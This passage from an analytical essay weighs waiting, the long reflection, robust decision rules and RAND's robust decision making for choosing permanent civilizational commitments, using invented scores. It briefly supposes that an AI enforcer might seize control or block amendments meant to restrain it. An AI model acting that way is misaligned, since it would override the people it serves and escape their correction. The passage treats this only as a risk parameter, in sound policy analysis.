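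The founders could also require more support for some amendments than for others. Myanmar's 2008 constitution, for example, requires both a vote of 75% of the legislature and a referendum to change certain clauses. A charter could reserve its strictest requirement for amendments that would take away later people's power to amend, and let an ordinary majority change the rest. However, it would be hard to decide which requirement should apply to changes in who may vote. Digital minds might need an easy way to gain the vote, but that could let someone with enough computers create a majority by running many digital minds.

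## Fixing nothing yet

Wait keeps every other commitment available, but it rarely wins on the shared table of invented scores. Those scores are for waiting as a final state, while its supporters defend it as a step towards a better-informed choice. Its value therefore depends on what people might learn and what might happen to them before they learn it.

### What the chance to learn is worth

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced quasi-option value, the extra value of preserving something when people may learn more before they decide what to do with it.

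OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government can keep or irreversibly convert to farmland. Waiting and then converting the forest is worth 140 in total. Keeping it is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable. If these two cases are equally likely, deciding today to keep the forest forever is worth (320 + 60)/2 = 190. Waiting is worth (320 + 140)/2 = 230, because the government will keep the forest only if that turns out to be better. The quasi-option value is the difference, 40.

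This value is always positive, but waiting can still be a mistake. The government should wait if immediate conversion were worth 200, but it should convert the forest now if conversion were worth 250, even though it would give up a chance to learn worth 40. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, made this point against the economist A. M. Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the overall advantage of preservation. They agreed with him that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit to add to a list. It corrects the common error of replacing an uncertain future with its average and forgetting that people can act on what they learn.

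The correction may be large or small. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about the forests' value. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the cost of giving up a year's learning was more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

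The case for waiting is weaker if people can learn only by acting. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field holds oil, and Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development. Probably only some moral learning requires acting. People can find a flaw in a theory without adopting it permanently, but they may have to live under a charter to discover what it is like. Even then, a small or temporary trial could teach them much of this without committing all resources. Partial commitment also complicates the theory, because Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some results for an all-or-nothing choice need changing when people can develop part of the land.

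### A choice between committing and waiting

Suppose that two moral views are equally credible. Committing to the right one scores 100 and committing to the wrong one scores 0, so committing now has an expected score of 50. Waiting reveals the right view with chance q. If it reveals nothing, people commit anyway and again expect 50. But with chance h, someone else imposes an outcome worth 0 while they wait. The expected score of waiting is

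(1 − h) × [100q + 50(1 − q)] = 50(1 − h)(1 + q).

Waiting is better than committing if h is below q/(1 + q), which is one third when q is 0.5. Even if waiting were certain to reveal the right view, h would have to be below one half, because committing at once has an even chance of being right.

The same test applies to each further century of waiting. If the hazard is 1% per century, waiting another century is worthwhile only if the chance of discovering the right view in that time is at least slightly more than 1%. A civilization should therefore stop waiting if its moral inquiry stalls, even if the hazard has not risen.

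Small hazards also add up over a long wait. If waiting 10,000 years had a 50% chance of revealing the right view, the hazard would have to stay below about 0.4% per century for the wait to be worthwhile.

### The long reflection and viatopia

The long reflection is a proposal to make waiting both safe and productive. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, defines it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilization works out what is ultimately of value (MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). People might want such a period before taking an irreversible step such as spreading to the stars.

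The best-known advocates of fixing nothing yet are William MacAskill and Toby Ord. MacAskill has imagined 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. Ord gave more detail in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay by the researcher Wei Dai. He would have people reflect, ideally for thousands of years, before anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans), and use narrower tools such as theorem provers to help. He would not ban all new technology, only delay radical steps until people had judged the risk low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. He is wary of giving the process a formal structure because he thinks philosophy, politics and religion produced dramatic moral improvement over the past three thousand years without one.

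In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) wants a similar delay but thinks "reflection" understates the problem. Dai argues that people are bad at philosophy, don't realize how bad they are, are easy to manipulate and care a great deal about status. They would have to correct these flaws first, so more time to think would not be enough. Ord would remove the main threats to humanity before the reflection begins, but Dai thinks humanity cannot be secure until the correction is mostly finished, because its own flaws could send the process off course. If Dai is right, h stays well above zero even after every outside threat is gone.

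MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, travellers lost in the wilderness can see the sense in climbing to higher ground, even though they may not know where they should end up. The long reflection is one version of viatopia. MacAskill rejects designing a utopia, because past utopias look terrible to later generations. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, since superintelligence will raise many huge problems at once and people will need some way to prioritize.

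His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. The list also includes open options, people who are able and willing to examine their values, and debates in which better arguments win over time. Finally, a viatopia's structures must be hard to overturn. This last condition means a viatopia is not a pure case of Wait, because a society that protects its way of debating from being overturned has already adopted part of Procedure.

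### Whether anyone could keep the pause

People might have to make irreversible choices just to begin a long reflection. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, and that people would want to reflect before creating either. Groups would also be tempted to break a pause. If the first group to explore the galaxy gains enough, each group has a reason to leave early, and a stronger one if it expects others to. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. EA Forum's *Long reflection* notes that such trade-offs may make it a mistake to divide history into a stage for reducing risk and a later one for reflection.

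A much shorter reflection would be easier to protect. Stocker considers the possibility that computers could complete it in days, since all the thinking humans have ever done may amount to about 10<sup>36</sup> operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10<sup>42</sup> per second. But people would first have to build that computer, and they could make irreversible mistakes before finishing it.

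MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power strong enough to protect reflection and limit competition might make its own values permanent. In the waiting example, suppose rivals pose a hazard of 0.4, and an enforcer would cut this to 0.1 but has a 0.3 chance of seizing control itself. The total hazard is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, which is barely below 0.4 and still too high to justify waiting when q is 0.5.

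Hanson also doubts that AI will let anyone take over the world and keep its values fixed. If he is right, h may be small to begin with, and a civilization could wait without an enforcer.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", because the proposals sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. Goldstein and Salib would rely on markets and democracy, adapted to include AI systems. They point out that Marx identified real dangers in industrialization but wrongly predicted a crisis. Wages rose and political power spread, because liberal institutions adjusted in ways nobody could have foreseen. They expect similar adjustments even if a few owners claim space resources first, since Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had enormous early leads and neither dominates its market today. But Standard Oil was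 subject to a government that could break it up, so its history is little evidence about a power that no government could break up, which is the danger that h represents.

### Whether reflection would settle anything

MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Stocker, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, doubts this. Classical and Christian values are still unreconciled after two thousand years of shared history, and even within the classical world, Athens and Sparta pursued goods that no single city could combine. Several ways of organizing society might each be worth choosing but be incompatible with one another.

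A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that slightly different methods of reflection could end in strong disagreement, since what people read first affects how they judge everything they read later. The commenter still favours giving society more time, because people with different blind spots can correct one another.

If reflection cannot settle anything, q is 0 and waiting is worse than committing whenever there is any hazard. But people might learn something useful without discovering a moral truth. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives an option value from uncertainty about future preferences. A civilization that wants later people to live as they prefer can gain from waiting to learn their preferences, even if those people never agree. This supports keeping several arrangements possible more than it supports waiting for a final answer to impose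 on everyone.

### Why caution can favour committing

Nobody can estimate h precisely. Suppose q is 0.5 and h could be from 0.1 to 0.5. Waiting is then worth between 37.5 and 67.5, while committing is worth 50.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | commit, because waiting could be worth as little as 37.5 |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | either |
| Minimax regret | wait, with a largest regret of 12.5 against 17.5 |
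| Robust satisficing, bar of 50 | commit, which always meets the bar |
| Robust satisficing, bar of 60 | wait, which meets the bar if h is at most 0.2 |

The table measures each option's regret against the better of the two options at the same value of h. If we instead measured regret against committing to the view that turns out to be right, which always scores 100, minimax regret would also favor committing.

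Gamma-maximin commits here because the example includes uncertainty about rivals but gives each moral view a precise credence. If the credence in each view could instead be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, committing could be worth as little as 30. The lowest value of waiting is 0.5 × (50 + 0.5 × 30) = 32.5, so gamma-maximin waits, as it does whenever the lowest credence is below one third. But if q could also be 0, gamma-maximin commits again, because waiting might then add a hazard and teach people nothing.

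Keeping options open protects people from their own moral errors but exposes them to whoever acts first. A cautious civilization should worry more about whichever risk could plausibly be worse, so caution alone does not favour waiting. The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy. Governments that postpone cutting emissions avoid spending money they cannot recover, but they let warming continue, which may also be irreversible. The chapter adds that waiting may still help when probabilities are unknown, because people may learn them. A civilization might, for example, use a short delay to find out how close its rivals are to taking control.

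### Abandoning a plan after learning more

The case for waiting depends on people using what they learn, but under some robust rules, they would drop a good plan when the information arrives. Suppose a civilization has a credence of one third in total welfare. Suffering first and self-government share the other two thirds, in unknown proportions. An inquiry will establish only whether self-government is correct. If it is, people will adopt a charter that suits it, and if not, they will commit to one of the other two views. A commitment scores 100 if it fits the correct view and 0 otherwise.

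Before the inquiry, a plan to fall back on suffering first is worth exactly 66.7, because it succeeds if either suffering first or self-government is correct. A plan to fall back on total welfare could be worth anything from 33.3 to 100. Gamma-maximin therefore selects suffering first as the fallback.

Then the inquiry rules out self-government. The credence in total welfare is now between one third and 1, and the credence in suffering first is between 0 and two thirds. Committing to total welfare is worth at least 33.3, while committing to suffering first could be worth 0, so gamma-maximin now selects total welfare, although the plan already allowed for this result.

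Minimax regret leads to the same switch if people measure regret against a commitment to the correct view. Before the inquiry, the largest expected regret is 33.3 for the suffering-first fallback and 66.7 for the total-welfare fallback. Afterwards, it is 100 for suffering-first and still 66.7 for total-welfare. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both fallbacks at both times, so they allow the switch without requiring it. Someone who maximized expected score with a single probability distribution would never switch in this way.

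One reply is to apply the rules to whole plans, then carry out the chosen plan even if the rules later recommend something else. This also solves Elga's puzzle about the two bets. Refusing both is worse than taking both on every distribution, so maximality forbids the plan of refusing both. A single person might reasonably follow this advice, but it is harder to ask of a civilization, whose plan would pass to people who never chose it. They would have to commit to suffering first because of possibilities that their ancestors had considered and the inquiry had since ruled out.

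The planners could instead bind their successors. By their own reckoning, the switch would cut the plan's guaranteed value from 66.7 to 33.3, so under gamma-maximin they could give up as much as half of the original value to prevent it. But a rule that bound people to a plan for thousands of years would itself be the kind of permanent commitment they were waiting to avoid.

If they do neither, they should expect the switch and judge waiting by what their successors will actually do. Waiting then has a minimum expected score of 33.3, the same as committing to total welfare immediately. Gamma-maximin therefore ranks the two equally, and even a tiny hazard makes committing rank higher, although the inquiry might have tripled the expected score.

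### What delay costs

Delay has drawbacks even if no rival interferes. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes misses a window of opportunity, as when rivals will sign an agreement only while they don't know who will win. If waiting made whatever people finally chose worth 5% less, the highest acceptable hazard in the example would fall from about 33% to about 30%.

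Delay seems to matter little over cosmic timescales. Ord calculated that humanity could wait at most millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future. MacAskill's 10,000 years would be 0.001% of a billion-year future. People who value total welfare and count distant lives equally should therefore worry much more about the hazard than about the delay.

The losses to people who live during the pause may be much larger. Stocker asks why 500 generations should sacrifice their own interests for people even more distant from them than the pyramid builders are. He quotes Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical, who objected to treating the living as columns that hold up a floor for others to dance on. These generations would sacrifice less under Ord's version, because most technology could continue to improve. Supporters of suffering first object that any agony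 a ban would have prevented continues while people deliberate, and that the victims gain nothing from a wiser decision later.

### Whether later people would choose well

Delay improves a decision only if later people will know more or the available actions will get better. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far, and Dai is unsure that people can correct their flaws at all. Ord is more hopeful, because moral progress continued even when few people were free to think about moral questions. But the present generation also has the flaws Dai lists, so they are also a reason to distrust any permanent commitment it makes now.

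Later people might also learn the right answer and ignore it. Suppose there is a probability b that they waste their options and produce an outcome worth 0. This has the same effect as a second hazard. When q is 0.5 and h is 0.1, waiting beats committing only if b is below about 26%.

Supporters of suffering first have particular reason to fear misuse, because the freedom to choose later includes the freedom to create torment. This is a serious argument for Ban. But any generation that disapproved of its descendants could use the same argument to justify binding them, so the argument needs better evidence than a prediction that later people will hold different values.

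The hazard also reduces the choice that people can expect to retain by waiting. If an outcome imposed by someone else would leave only one of eight acceptable arrangements, the expected retained choice from waiting is 1 − 7h/8. A charter that permanently disperses power retains 7/8, provided that it holds, so waiting retains less than the charter once h exceeds 1/7. Above that level, even people who care only about leaving choices to their successors have a reason to fix something now.

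## Testing the whole set of commitments with robust decision making

Every rule so far selects from a fixed list, so the result can be no better than the best option on the list. Robust decision making (RDM), a method from RAND, is meant to improve the options. Analysts run each strategy through a computer model of many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it to handle them. Nobody seems to have published an RDM study of permanent commitments, but the method's early studies show how one might work.

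### A climate study, step by step

According to economic theory, a carbon tax cuts emissions more efficiently than subsidies for clean technology unless markets fail. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked when governments should use both. They built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many decision-makers affect one another. The agents were producers that chose among energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions. Agents differed in how they weighed cost against performance and in how much they disliked risk. They learned about a new technology by asking others who had used it, and the technology could become cheaper as more of them adopted it.

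The model had more than 40 parameters, and for many of them nobody had good enough evidence to set a probability distribution. Robalino and Lempert gave the uncertain ones plausible ranges instead. They then kept only combinations that roughly reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995, and in which no new technology grew from 1% to half of the market in less than 20 years. A computer search found 1,611 such combinations. The annual emissions they implied for the coming century differed by more than a factor of ten.

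The three strategies were a tax, a subsidy, and a combination of the two. Each could adjust to events. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but returned to its starting level if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy ended permanently once low-emission technology had half the market, or if the technology's share had not reached a fifth after 15 years.

Testing every combination of parameters would have taken too long, so Robalino and Lempert used the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters most affected the future market share of low-emission technology. They picked four, added one for the damage from climate change, and tested the strategies on a grid of values for these five while holding the rest at their averages. They measured each strategy's regret in economic output.

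The tax alone did best when agents had similar preferences, learned little from one another and gained little from wider adoption. When preferences varied more and the effects of learning and wider adoption were larger, combining the tax with subsidies did best. Subsidies alone were never a viable response. Variety among agents mattered even when their average preferences stayed the same, because a subsidy can win over the few who already like a new technology, and their experience then makes it cheaper and less risky for everyone else.

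Robalino and Lempert used probabilities only at the end, when they asked how likely these social benefits would have to be for a government to prefer the combination. They found that odds of about 1 to 2 were enough. They also searched about 5,000 more points across the full range of parameters for cases that contradicted their conclusion. The tax alone performed better if agents did not learn, if they learned little and had identical preferences, or if energy costs had no effect on growth. At some other points, results varied too much between runs to tell which strategy was better. The search could not rule out further exceptions.

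### More than one measure of success

That study measured success by economic output, which is little use to people who disagree about what success is. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) varied the measure of success as well as the future. Their simple model of economic growth and the environment over the 21st century had 43 inputs and divided the world into a rich North and a poorer South. Two of their four measures combined income and life expectancy, one for the North and one for the whole world. The other two added the health of the environment. They calculated regret separately for each combination of future and measure, and they call a strategy robust if its regret is small across many futures and on different measures.

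Lempert and colleagues also describe relative regret, which divides regret by the best available performance. Missing out on $100 seems worse if the best strategy earned $200 than if it earned $1,000,000. On the shared table of invented scores, Ban and Procedure tie for the lowest maximum relative regret, at 50%. Multiplying all of one view's scores by k doesn't change this result, so inflating total welfare's scores can't make One goal win. But relative regret depends on where each view's zero is. Adding 10 points to every suffering-first score would lower Procedure's maximum relative regret to 45% and break the tie.

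The four measures differ much less than moral views do. None of them accounts for who makes the decisions, and Lempert and colleagues scaled all four to produce similar ranges of numbers, which assumes away the hardest part of intertheoretic comparison. The measures also discount the future. At the 2% annual rate that Lempert and colleagues used to compare past centuries, a benefit 1,000 years away counts about one 400-millionth as much as the same benefit now. A study of permanent commitments that used such a rate would ignore nearly everyone the commitments would bind.

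Later researchers have examined disagreement about values more directly. Behnam Taebi, Jan Kwakkel and Céline Kermisch wrote in 2020 about normative uncertainty in climate policy, where incompatible courses of action may each be partly defensible. In 2017, Julianne Quinn and colleagues compared rival framings of a water policy problem by optimizing the operation of four reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin under several definitions of its goals. Policies that minimized expected flood damage turned out to raise the risk of catastrophic floods, because they favoured hydropower. People who agree that suffering comes first could face a similar surprise if one model minimized expected suffering and another was designed to avoid the worst outcomes.

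### What permanence takes away

Lempert and colleagues first tested fixed strategies, each of which added a set amount to the rate at which economic growth becomes less polluting. A slight increase looked good when they considered only income and life expectancy in the North, but it did badly in many futures once they included the environment or the South. No fixed strategy was robust. They then tried setting emissions milestones and adjusting policy to meet them. This was more robust, but a computer search found futures in which it failed too. Their next strategy, Safety Valve, relaxed the milestones if they became too expensive. It did well on all four measures in nearly every future.

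Both improvements came from letting policy respond to events. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, describe their framework as focused on flexibility, with policies that can be designed to change with circumstances. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013, adds a map of possible sequences of actions. A coastal city, for example, might plan to raise its dikes until the sea reaches a certain level, and then either build a barrier or move people inland. Its planners would monitor the sea and make sure both options remained possible until then.

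A permanent commitment removes the ability to change course, so One goal is a dead end on a map of pathways. Lempert and colleagues' model has a second period, in which future decision-makers see the environmental damage and choose the policy they prefer. A model of One goal would either omit this period or let them choose only how to pursue the founders' goal.

Founders could still write automatic adjustments into a permanent text. For example, a ban on extreme suffering might apply to a type of digital mind whenever the evidence that it could suffer reached a stated level. This would work like the rule that ended the subsidy in the climate study. It would handle developments the founders had foreseen, but it would not help if people later discovered that the test measured the wrong thing.

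Pathways are more useful before anyone makes a permanent commitment. A civilization could start with Wait and agree to adopt Procedure if the chance of a rival seizing control passed a certain level. It would also need to know how long Procedure takes to set up, because a warning that came too late would be useless.

### Designing a study of permanent commitments

Lempert and colleagues sort the inputs to an RDM study into four groups, which would also suit permanent commitments.

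| Group | Contents for permanent commitments |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | whether rivals seize control, whether the definition of suffering is right, how many digital minds exist, how reliably AI enforcers obey |
| Policy levers | the six candidate commitments and their terms, such as the majority needed for an amendment |
| Relationships | a model of how each commitment holds, erodes or falls to a faction |
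| Measures | the moral views, each with its own bar for an acceptable outcome |

A computer would score every commitment by every moral view across thousands of combinations of values for the uncertain factors. Analysts would then look for conditions that separate acceptable results from failures.

To illustrate with two uncertainties, let q be the chance that the founders define extreme suffering wrongly, and v the chance that later voters forbid it under Procedure. As before, Ban scores 90 − 60q on suffering first. Procedure scores 80 on that view if voters forbid extreme suffering and 10 if they permit it, so it averages 10 + 70v. Suppose an option fails if it scores below 50 on any view. If q and v each take the 11 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 121 futures. Ban fails only when q is 0.7 or more, so it passes in 77 of them. Procedure fails when v is 0.5 or less, so it passes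 in 55. Both fail in 24 futures, where the founders' definition is probably wrong and later voters are no more likely to forbid extreme suffering than to permit it. One goal and Wait fail in all 121.

These counts depend on the grid and are not probabilities. The conditions in which each option fails are more useful, because they suggest what a better option would have to do. Mogensen and Thorstad quote RDM researchers who wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. A study of permanent commitments should therefore report where each option fails and which credences would justify choosing it, and leave the choice to the decision-makers.

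Deciding which futures are plausible would be harder. Robalino and Lempert could discard any combination of parameters that did not reproduce the energy market of 1995, but no one has data on permanent commitments that AI systems enforce. Modellers could use the record of written constitutions to rule out some assumptions about how people behave under a charter, but that record contains little evidence about AI enforcers. Much of the result would therefore depend on the modellers' judgment.

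Lempert and colleagues advise including a future if in doubt, because omitting one can hide a strategy's weakness, while people can remove an implausible one later. This is good advice when looking for failures, but under minimax regret a single far-fetched future could then determine the choice, as they recognize. They add that the rule can be undemocratic, since a view counts equally however many people hold it, and that participants can manipulate it by lying about the weights they give to different futures. They recommend that the group keep revising its strategies and state openly in which futures and on which values the chosen one does badly. People making a permanent commitment could do this only before adopting it.

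### A ban that later people can revise

Ban fails when the founders write a bad definition that nobody can correct, and Procedure fails when voters permit extreme suffering. A constitution could avoid both problems by banning extreme suffering from the start and letting later people revise the ban and its definitions through a demanding process, which would be the only permanent part.

Suppose this revisable ban scores 70 on total welfare, 80 on suffering first and 80 on self-government (these scores are also invented). It scores lower than Ban on suffering first because people might repeal it, and lower than Procedure on self-government because the founders have made one policy harder to change than the rest.

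| Rule | Choice among the original four | Result for the revisable ban | Chance of repeal at which it loses its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Ban, with a lowest score of 50 | chosen, with 70 | 43% |
| Minimax regret | Procedure, with a largest regret of 45 | chosen, with 30 | 50% |
| Expected score, equal credences | Procedure, with 68.3 | chosen, with 76.7 | 36% |
| Gamma-maximin, credences from 0.2 to 0.6 | Ban, with a lowest expected score of 60 | chosen, with 74 | 43% |
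| Maximality and E-admissibility, same credences | Ban and Procedure both permitted | the only option permitted | 5% |

The new option, the revisable ban, wins because it does fairly well on every view, though it isn't the best on any of them. It also avoids the problem of irrelevant alternatives that affected Procedure. It still wins if One goal is removed, and its largest regret falls from 30 to 15.

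Robust satisficing is less favourable to the revisable ban. The ban meets any bar up to 70 on all three views, and any bar up to 80 on two. Above 80 it fails on all three, while each of the original options still meets a bar of 85 on one view. So people who would accept only an excellent outcome on their own view have no reason to want this compromise.

Adding the revisable ban also doesn't settle the matter for people with very imprecise credences. If each credence can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, maximality and E-admissibility permit all five options, including One goal. With a credence of 0.8 in total welfare, One goal has an expected score of 80, compared with 72 for the revisable ban. The minimum credence must now fall to about 0.136 before One goal is permitted, compared with 0.139 without the new option.

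All these results depend on the revisable ban scoring 80 on suffering first, which assumes that the ban lasts. If later people repealed it and permitted extreme suffering, that score might fall to 10, the same as Procedure's. The last column of the table gives the chance of repeal at which each rule stops selecting the revisable ban, or stops treating it as the only permitted option. For most of the rules that chance is substantial, but maximality and E-admissibility permit Ban again at about 4.8%. If repeal is treated as a separate state instead of being averaged into the score, the revisable ban's lowest score is 10, so maximin selects Ban again, even if a wrong definition could reduce Ban's score to 30.

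The two scores of 80 may also be hard to achieve together. A very demanding amendment process protects potential victims but makes the right to revise the ban nearly worthless, and easing the process to restore that right weakens the protection. The ban would also need an enforcer that could inspect any computer, and an enforcer that powerful might block the amendments meant to restrain it. Analysts should search as hard for futures in which this option fails as they did for the others. Lempert and colleagues tested each of their improved strategies this way and kept finding futures in which it failed.

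### How much choice each option leaves

The scores don't directly measure how much each commitment leaves for later people to decide. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 20 acceptable long-run arrangements. One goal leaves 1 of them possible, Ban leaves 14, Procedure leaves 17, and Wait leaves all 20 at the moment of decision. Retained choice, the share of arrangements still possible, is 0.05 for One goal, 0.70 for Ban, 0.85 for Procedure and 1 for Wait.

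| Rule | Choice among the original four | Retained choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Ban | 0.70 |
| Gamma-maximin, credences from 0.2 to 0.6 | Ban | 0.70 |
| Minimax regret | Procedure | 0.85 |
| Expected score, equal credences | Procedure | 0.85 |
| Maximality and E-admissibility, same credences | Ban or Procedure | 0.70 or 0.85 |
| Robust satisficing, bar of 50 | Ban | 0.70 |
| Robust satisficing, bar of 70 | Procedure | 0.85 |
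| Robust satisficing, bar above 95 | One goal | 0.05 |

None of these rules selects Wait, although it leaves the most choice. Maximin and gamma-maximin, the most pessimistic rules in the table, leave less choice than minimax regret because they protect people from the worst scores, and with these numbers a permanent ban does that well.

No rule in the table directly maximizes retained choice. If the founders learned that Procedure ruled out ten additional acceptable arrangements, no rule's result would change unless they also changed Procedure's scores. Someone who maximized retained choice would choose Wait, but would ignore how good each arrangement is and how likely people are to reach it.

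A civilization could instead score retained choice from 0 to 100 and add it to the table as a fourth column. If the three moral views share the remaining weight equally, Wait has the highest average when retained choice has more than 40% of the total weight, and Procedure has the highest average below that. Supporters of total welfare might object that this counts freedom twice, because options that leave later people free already score higher under self-government.

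How much choice the revisable ban retains depends on whether people can actually revise it. If they can, they can reach the same 17 arrangements as under Procedure. If the amendment process turns out to be impossible to complete, the revisable ban rules out everything that either Ban or Procedure rules out. That leaves 11 to 14, depending on how many arrangements both Ban and Procedure rule out.

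### Whether RDM leads to better decisions

RDM has no long-run record. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that researchers developed its tools recently, for policies whose effects will take decades or longer to appear. Some studies have evaluated the tools, but they measure how decision-makers use and perceive them now, not how the decisions turn out. Plenty of evidence shows that traditional methods fail under deep uncertainty, but not that RDM does better than other alternatives.

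Supporters could reply that RDM should work, given what psychologists know about human reasoning. People tend to neglect inconvenient facts, and a computer can search for counterexamples to a plan they like. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that there is very little evidence about which methods produce good results over long periods. If there were more, the uncertainty would not be so deep. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing must rest mainly on intuitions about how to choose, though they don't rule out indirect evidence.

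Lempert and colleagues give examples of long-term policies that succeeded without RDM. One is the Western strategy of containing Soviet communism, which they say worked almost exactly as intended after 40 years. They credit planning, skill and luck, and note that governments often carried out the strategy differently from its original design. This is some evidence for policies that can adapt, but not for making a policy permanent.

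Researchers could test one part of the method much sooner by giving several groups the same draft charter, with flaws planted in it, and seeing whether the groups using RDM find more of them. This would show whether RDM helps people notice planted flaws, but not whether it would reveal the unknown flaws in a real charter.
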